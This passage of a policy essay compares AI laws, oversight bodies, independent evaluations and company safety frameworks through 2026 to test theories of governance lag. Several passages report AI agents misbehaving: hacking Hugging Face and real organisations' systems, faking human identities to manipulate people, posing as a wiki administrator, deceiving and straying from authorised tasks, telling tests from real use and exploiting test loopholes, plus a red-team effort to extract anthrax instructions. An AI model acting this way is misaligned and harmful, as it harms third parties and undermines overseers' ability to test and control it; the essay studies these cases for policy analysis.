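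The agency nevertheless drafted separate rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. Under the final version, in force since 15 August 2023, providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy, and models that companies do not offer to the public in China are exempt. Providers must also keep generated content in line with "core socialist values". China moved quickly partly because its regulators already policed online speech and could issue rules without a vote in the legislature. They also wanted to control what people read, a need that would have arisen with much weaker models.

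South Korea's National Assembly passed a framework act on AI on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed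 a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

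Newsom faulted a bill for regulating AI models instead of their uses, while EU legislators had started with uses and found that they needed rules for models as well. If officials facing the same technology at about the same time disagree about which approach fits it, nobody can determine the right response from the technology alone.

| Rule | Adopted | In force | Full months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
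| China, deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 1 |
| China, generative AI | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 8 |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| South Korea, framework act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 37 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| New York, frontier AI law | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 49 |
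| EU duties for high-risk uses | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 60 |
| United States, federal statute on advanced AI | None | None | 48 so far |

The table counts a right to information and a ban equally, though they are not equivalent. Shaoshan Liu (2026) suggests a stricter standard in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which is about robots that run on AI models. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support, which excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. Liu also considers how many cases a response covers, because a government may react quickly to the small part of a problem it can see. Every law in the table counts as substantive once it applies, but their coverage differs greatly. California's main duties fall on a handful of companies, while the Chinese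 rules reach every public chatbot in the country.

### Washington and the export controls

Congress has not passed a law on advanced AI, but two presidents have used older laws to act on it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their safety tests. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

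In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order did not define the models it covered, and that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

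Ten days later the government took a far stronger measure. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. It had released Fable widely only that week (Gulf News, *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

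The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so the only detailed account comes from the company subject to the controls. MeriTalk reported that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some users on 27 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

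The government did not publish the legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the most likely one as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

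Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result amounts to a licensing system, in which the government now sets the standard for a model, chooses who may use it first and decides when the public may have it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the fuller argument. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, lists what the public did not know about the framework, including which models it covered and whether companies could still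 share models with foreign governments.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, had already described the June order as an involuntary approval system. But "licensing" may still be too strong a word. Conner's evidence covers two companies in one month, and nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the same process governed the models released in the autumn. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for the documents, according to Joe Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Another article on Just Security argued that a compulsory permit without a law behind it would quickly fail in court, but no judge had to decide because Anthropic complied.

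### Do old powers used within days count as a lag?

If any binding act ends a lag, the American lag in June 2026 lasted a few days, because officials used an eight-year-old statute in the week Fable came out. The statute predates GPT-3, so by this measure the law was well ahead of the technology.

Ogburn would not have accepted that measure, because he thought a lag ended only when an adequate institution was in place. The 12 June letter was inadequate. Its rule about foreigners cut off Americans too, the company did not know what it had to fix, and the government reversed itself after 18 days. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer objected that officials had used export control law for a purpose it was not designed for. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in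 statute.

The United States is best described as having both a quick response and a lag. An old law let officials stop a release but gave them no standard for deciding when to do so. Liu's definition of lag covers this case because it includes a mismatch in capability as well as a delay. Herbert Hoover was in a similar position in 1925, when he allocated radio frequencies under a law written for ships.

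The June letter also complicates Dickinson's case for relying on general law, because no court was involved. He warns that when formal rulemaking becomes too difficult, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which the public can't easily see or challenge. The Commerce Department's letter fits that warning, although it resulted more from the lack of a suitable statute than from too much procedure.

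### Did governments build the boom?

Doezema and Frahm object to the idea that governments were catching up with AI, arguing that governments had helped create it. In 2023 newspapers were comparing AI to a horse that had bolted, and an open letter with some 30,000 signatures called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, partly to give policymakers time. But since 2017 Canada, France, Germany and other countries had published strategies for moving AI out of the laboratory and into business. Britain gave AI companies tax breaks, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

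Doezema and Frahm argue that governments had planned the rules for AI. An American government council published a report on preparing for AI in 2016, and almost fifty countries later signed AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Companies had a large part in this work. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to big technology firms. The European Commission described the AI Act itself as a way to give people "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions". Doezema and Frahm conclude that ChatGPT was a product of public policy. In their view, the idea that law lags behind technology hides the choice of whether to promote AI at all, which voters might have wanted to debate.

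One objection to Doezema and Frahm's argument is that promoting AI is different from overseeing it. A research grant protects nobody from a faulty model, so it is not adaptive culture in Ogburn's sense. A government can therefore fund AI early and still be late to protect people from it. Doezema and Frahm partly concede this, since they describe the ethics guidelines of those years as unenforceable. They also don't measure how much public money contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI is a private company, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in it in 2019 was about seven times as large as the institutes programme they cite. Their case would be stronger if they traced the public research grants that sustained work on neural networks before companies became interested.

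Doezema and Frahm's argument is stronger as an explanation of delay. If officials wanted people to adopt AI quickly, part of the wait for binding rules was deliberate. None of Ogburn's six reasons covers a government that sees the case for a rule but prefers growth. The American record supports this explanation. Trump's order opens by praising the removal of the previous administration's constraints on AI developers, and it came 16 months after he revoked an order that would have made the largest developers report their safety tests. Competitiveness was also a stated goal of the EU's 2026 amendments. Doezema and Frahm were less accurate about the AI Act's content. They expected legislators to keep the focus on risky uses. Legislators did so for most systems, but they also gave the makers of general-purpose models separate duties.

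### How Ogburn's claims did

The claim that wide use comes before rules narrowly holds if wide use began with ChatGPT, which came out 41 days before China's deep synthesis rules took effect. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, mentioned algorithms for generating content, but officials had not written them with language models in mind. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If wide use means hundreds of millions of regular users, however, both sets of Chinese rules came first. As with cars, the claim is safest if it says only that a working example existed before anyone wrote a rule for it.

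The six main laws in the table took effect between three and seven years after GPT-3. The median for the five older technologies was seven years, so legislators have not been slower with AI than with cars or radio. This is some evidence against the pacing problem, at least against its claim that lawmaking has slowed down. It does not show that the laws kept up, because the models changed far more in four years than radio sets did. The comparison also leaves out governments that have not acted, such as the US Congress, which has waited six years since GPT-3. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, so a shortage of proposals does not explain the delay.

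The misfit claim has the least evidence, because AI has no equivalent of Ogburn's figures on injured workers. Bengio and colleagues say that the harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited, so nobody can work out what share of victims the existing law helped. The EU's new bans show that a misfit can be partial. According to the amending regulation's preamble, making such sexual images may already be a crime, so the gap was mainly in the law on companies that sell the tools. Most of the firm evidence is about new rules that fitted badly, which Ogburn's theory does not predict.

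So far, the record supports Ogburn better on causes. His general causes imply that countries with the same technology should act at roughly similar times, and the existing AI laws took effect within four years of one another, whereas Germany and the United States were about thirty years apart on workers' compensation. This result is provisional, because the gap will grow for as long as Congress does nothing. The details depended more on particular institutions and people. Chinese regulators needed no legislature, one governor's veto delayed California by more than a year, and a new president removed the only federal reporting requirement. Ogburn's theory treats a response as permanent, so it does not cover a government that adopts a rule and then drops it. Neither does Taeyoon Kim's model, in which the institutional curve can only rise.

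### How the rival accounts did

Kingdon and Birkland's work on triggering events implies that a burst of measures will follow soon after a shock. China issued its second set of rules within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models within about a year. The US government produced an executive order, a ban and a secret framework within roughly four months of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. The EU ban on sexual images came about seven months after the Grok scandal. As the account predicts, some of these measures resembled older ones. The Congressional Research Service noted that several tasks in Trump's order were similar to ones in Biden's. South Korea and California fit less well, since they legislated two years or more after ChatGPT with no obvious AI disaster to prompt them. A fairer test would use events chosen in advance, but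 this has not been done.

Interest-group accounts best fit the events in California. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the 2024 bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 bill, which imposed lighter requirements on developers, and he signed it. The accounts are less accurate in predicting that rules will hurt small rivals most. California's heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU's amendments extended several concessions from small companies to mid-sized ones.

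The 12 June letter is also hard to explain with interest-group accounts, because a public body blocked a leading company's model against its wishes. It is limited evidence against them, because it applied to one company and left its rivals' models on sale. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the Defense Department had already designated the company a supply chain risk in February. If so, the cause was a political quarrel, which none of these theories covers.

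Co-production predicted what form AI laws would take, not when they would arrive, and it was largely right. The United States divided the work among existing departments and used an export control law. The EU wrote a law specifically about AI and built it on its existing system of product standards and inspections. Legislators also borrowed from the companies' own practices. California requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that 12 companies published or updated voluntarily in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. So far, the rules have most clearly affected when companies release models, as with GPT-5.6, and there is less evidence that they have changed how companies build them.

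Dickinson expected that officials would soon have to narrow the first laws written for AI, and they have done so repeatedly. China softened its draft, Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU postponed or loosened several parts of its Act. But the EU did not repeal its high-risk rules, and it widened the Act to cover a new harm. The EU said it postponed parts of the Act because the supporting standards did not exist, which is as much a reason to prepare better as to pass fewer laws.

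### Decisions due in 2027

The accounts disagree about what should happen next, so 2027 will be a better test than the years before it.

The four most important European dates fall in 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on combining the AI Act with existing product laws by 1 August. By 2 August, it must specify where those laws already give enough protection that some of the Act's requirements no longer apply. Guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September, and the duties for high-risk uses begin on 2 December.

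If Ogburn is right that institutions are slow for general reasons, some of the guidance will be late, and legislators may postpone the December date again. On the interest-group view, the date will move if large companies push for it, whether or not the standards are ready. More than forty European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. If the standards were finished by the summer and legislators still postponed the duties, that would favor the interest-group view, because the official reason for waiting would be gone. If triggering events drive legislation, there is no reason to expect changes without another scandal, after which new bans could pass within months. Jasanoff's approach suggests that legislators will move more products out of the AI Act and into their own laws, as they did with machinery. Dickinson's suggests that they will keep trimming the Act.

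In the United States, a new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses, though Trump can veto its bills. Sponsors will have to reintroduce bills the old Congress did not pass, including the Frontier Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, and the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025. Conner describes the first two as early attempts to deal with frontier models. The third would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

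Ogburn's reasons for lag suggest further delay. Two houses and a hostile president have to agree, and no single group both needs a law and has the power to pass it. The interest-group account suggests faster action, at least on a law that replaces differing state rules with one lighter federal rule. The June letter may lead AI companies to support a statute, as lawsuits led employers to support workers' compensation. Anthropic already wants one. On this account, a bill that overrides state laws should advance quickly, while one that adds strict federal duties to them should stall.

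The triggering-event account predicts that Congress will legislate within about 18 months of 12 June 2026, or by 12 December 2027. Several drafts already exist, so if Congress has passed nothing by then, the account will have failed in a case that should have suited it. The history of radio suggests that a court defeat for the government might speed up legislation. If a company released a model without the government's approval and won in court, as Zenith did in 1926, the informal system would collapse and Congress would have to decide who holds the power. If Congress does legislate, Jasanoff's approach predicts that it will give the job to the Commerce Department and the security agencies. Creating a single new licensing agency instead would be evidence against her approach.

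## AI oversight bodies: when they appeared and what they can do

Ogburn expected governments to adjust to a new technology more slowly than companies because governments are less directly involved with it. Britain and the United States each announced a specialised public body for AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. But Ogburn's claim about misfit concerns whether institutions suit the new conditions, and a government can open an office years before the office has the staff, access to models and legal powers to do its job. The lag may therefore continue even though these bodies were announced quickly.

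People disagree about what counts as adequate AI oversight, as they did about accident law. A fairly undemanding standard is that an oversight body should be able to find out whether a model is dangerous and, if it is, get something changed.

### When the bodies appeared

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI, with £100 million to spend. That November it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department announced an American AI Safety Institute in the same week. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

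The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before companies release them, advises ministers and allied governments, and has put more than £15 million into research grants. It can write to the Prime Minister, as it did on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), but it has no power to demand a model or stop a release.

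The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center access to new models before release, but it has no legal power over the companies. President Trump chose the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models his June 2026 framework covered.

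The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. The Commission created it in early 2024 and said it would employ more than 140 people. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

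| Body | Founded | Size | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff | None | By agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | More than 140 staff planned | Orders and fines since August 2026 | Can require it |
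| International network of institutes | May 2024 | Ten members' own staff | None | Through its members |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | None | None |

The British and American institutes appeared three years after GPT-3. That is a longer lag than for atomic energy and genetic engineering but a shorter one than for radio, IVF and cars. If only bodies with legal powers count, the European lag is six years, because the AI Office could not fine anyone until 30 months after its founding. On that definition, the British and American lags have not ended. Many new bodies appeared after ChatGPT, most of them with modest powers, which also fits the triggering-event account.

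The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help to write. It is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, and it recommends no policies. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition (Bengio et al., 2026) reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A yearly report can track a trend like that, but it is too infrequent to warn anyone about a particular model.

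### What testers can find out

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes how four experts at the British institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff, and other countries now treat it as a model.

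The institute depends on the companies for staff and information, as interest-group accounts predict. Relying on them for staff is the smaller concern, since people who have built these models are more likely to know where the models fail. The larger concern is information, because a company that dislikes the tests can stop sending models.

Testing before release gives governments some warning of what a model can do. The AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A warning about a closed model's hacking skill is therefore useful for perhaps half a year, after which people whom no company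 monitors can run a model with similar skill.

Tests of AI models are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. They also note that models improve from month to month while major laws take years. This difference matters most where a law contains a fixed technical measure.

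The strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act normally begin at 10²⁵ training calculations. Training compute was a convenient proxy for capability in 2023, because companies know the figure before release and models trained with more compute were usually more capable. But companies have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computing to work through intermediate steps before it answers. That computing does not count towards the threshold, so a model below it can outperform one above it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that thresholds of this kind have become weaker. The misfit is clearer here than in most cases, because the technology changed while the rule stayed the same. The Act does let the Commission apply its strictest duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

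Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). During the British institute's own security tests of an Anthropic model, agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people (Moody, 2026). The institute published an account of the incident, although some companies did not do this at first for their own incidents. Because the institute checks whether others can contain their models, it also has to be able to contain the models it tests.

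In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked that October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as on a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The government responded by promising the institute an extra £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory on biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money may well improve the testing, but it doesn't oblige companies to take part. Ministers announced these safety measures together with plans to spread the use of AI and help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

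### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-known evaluator outside government is METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally, which is described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the results in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They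 called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This was a fairly light review, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters for the misfit claim, because if the risk is low because the models are weak, the company's unchanged precautions can become inadequate as the models improve, just as the old forest policy did when timber grew scarce.

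Anthropic had already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone at the company noticed.

METR's access then improved considerably. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that the company would have no veto over their conclusions. The first results, published on 5 November, concerned the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but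 thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous edition, so the company was setting and revising the threshold as well as judging whether its own models had reached it.

Deeper access produces a better-informed judgment, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it might help rival developers. The evaluators could still publish their overall conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. The October reviewers had seen less but published everything they wrote.

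Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, explains why that is a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before these redactions. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy precautions that work, outside scientists, who gain less from speed, could join the debate, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. In her view, lasting safety will probably need shared technical standards that are enforced across the whole industry and across borders.

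Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR is too small, has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. An accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. He suspects the arrangement is a way to avoid real oversight.

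METR's published criticism is evidence against the idea that friendship has made its staff lenient. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. METR can find things out, which meets half the standard for an oversight body, but Anthropic decides whether anything changes.

### Companies' own frameworks

A voluntary commitment also counts as an institutional response, and most large AI developers have made one. In a typical safety framework, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes a test for it, and says what precautions it will take if a model passes the test. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Companies moved before governments, as Ogburn expected, but Anthropic's framework came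 only about six weeks before Britain launched its institute.

Such promises are easy to change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin wrote that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected to a second, weaker framework that contained no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei answered that the company needed flexibility and had made many expensive choices for safety, such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's law. He believes a leading company can raise standards for everyone.

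Flexibility is a fair reason to revise a technical threshold, and Asilomar's guidelines caused years of delay because they were hard to revise. It is a weaker reason for a company to remove a promise to stop, because such a promise is valuable for holding when the company would rather continue.

OpenAI provided a better test of whether a framework can hold back a product. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the company said it would slow model development while overhauling its research and training systems. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

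OpenAI gave up a finished product because of its own standard, with no law requiring it to, which is evidence that voluntary rules can work. It is harder to judge how much they would achieve without outside pressure, because OpenAI made the decision two months after a public embarrassment and two days before a Senate hearing on AI agents. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the successor is better aligned, the standard worked with a delay of about a month, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word that it is.

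### A proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

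Such an agreement needs a number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage the model has not seen and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. Over *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that companies agreed not to go below. Such a limit is attractive because two companies can run the same passage through their models and compare the results.

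Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. A company that had reached the limit could keep adding ability that way without improving the model's predictions of text.

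His last objection is the most serious. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning that summer to improve safety, so a limit on perplexity could reward the kind of training that worried them. Like the EU's compute threshold, it would also mostly capture the first stage of training and miss what companies add later. Kaplan works for a competitor and may prefer a measure that favours Anthropic, but this argument does not depend on his motives.

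The proposal looks like the kind of advance adaptation that Ogburn thought possible but difficult. But Altman and Brockman control only one company, and nobody has the influence over AI developers that the NIH had over biologists in the 1970s through its grants. Some developers are Chinese companies whose downloadable models are only months behind. Cotra points out that rivals find it hard, socially and legally, even to share detailed safety information in private. An agreement to hold back products would raise much bigger questions under competition law, so the companies may need governments just to make it lawful.

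Voluntary oversight would be a substitute for public oversight if it made laws weaker or less likely. This can happen without bad faith, as it may have with Hoover's voluntary radio system. Calvin lists another reason for suspicion, which is that Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his reading, made it very hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

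California's experience suggests the opposite, since its law made the voluntary safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stricter version of the law than the one passed. On this record, companies' own rules have done more to shape public rules than to prevent them. Companies' support for or opposition to laws as binding as their own promises will be better evidence of their intentions than the promises are.

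### Measuring the lag as it happens

Ogburn had to reconstruct his start dates decades later. In the paper on robots, Liu proposes indicators that people could record at the time, and separates three lags. An observational lag lasts until the authorities can see what companies are deploying and what it does. An institutional lag runs from there to a substantive response. A distributive lag runs from measurable harm to wages or jobs until help reaches the people affected. Each has an indicator:

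- Reporting latency is the time between an event and a reliable report of it.
- Institutional response time runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributional adjustment time is the delay before support reaches workers or regions.
- Coverage is the share of deployments that the reports include.

Liu imagines a warehouse review that begins automatically when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Liu has not tested these figures and offers them only to show how a trigger might work.

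The incidents of 2026 provide a rough test of the first two indicators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and announced three of the cases on 30 July. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found the fourth case, which dated from January, and published it on 9 September.

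Reporting latency for the fourth case was therefore between seven and eight months. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the case, and publication took at most six more weeks. Detection had failed, and the prospect of an outside review helped to fix it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding the known cases again shows only that the search catches incidents like them, and one version of Claude was checking the work of others.

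With OpenAI, the delay came partly from late disclosure. Moody describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and were posing as its administrator by 26 May. The public learned of this only in early September, though OpenAI seems to have known for months. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a similar account of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI disclosed part of the story at the end of July and METR revealed in August that things had been much worse. They are not neutral, since they campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI, but the dates are easy to check.

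The table measures reporting latency from the incident and everything else from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack at the end of July.

| Step | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports its January incident | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Public learns of OpenAI's agents on the wiki | Early September | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI says it will slow development | 18 August | Under 3 weeks |
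| METR publishes its investigation | 26 August | About 4 weeks |
| US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 30 September | About 2 months |
| Britain promises its institute £120 million | 23 October | About 12 weeks |
| Congress changes developers' legal duties | Not yet | Over 4 months so far |

The company again acted before the governments did. At the Senate hearing, Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told members that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed. By Liu's definition, a hearing does not end the lag because it changes nobody's obligations. The British money comes closer, but it was only promised, and it was for more testing, with no new powers for the testers. By the strict definition, the American response is still pending.

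These intervals are far more precise than Ogburn's. Measuring from METR's report instead of OpenAI's disclosure would shorten each one by about four weeks, whereas moving the start of his accident lag from 1850 to 1870 changed it by twenty years.

However, Liu's institutional clock starts only when somebody has verified a signal, so a government can appear to respond quickly even if a company hid the incident for a year. The time before verification and the time after it therefore have to be considered together. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, which ought to shorten the time before verification. But loss of control of a model counts under that law only if it causes death or injury, and none of the summer's break-ins is known to have hurt anyone.
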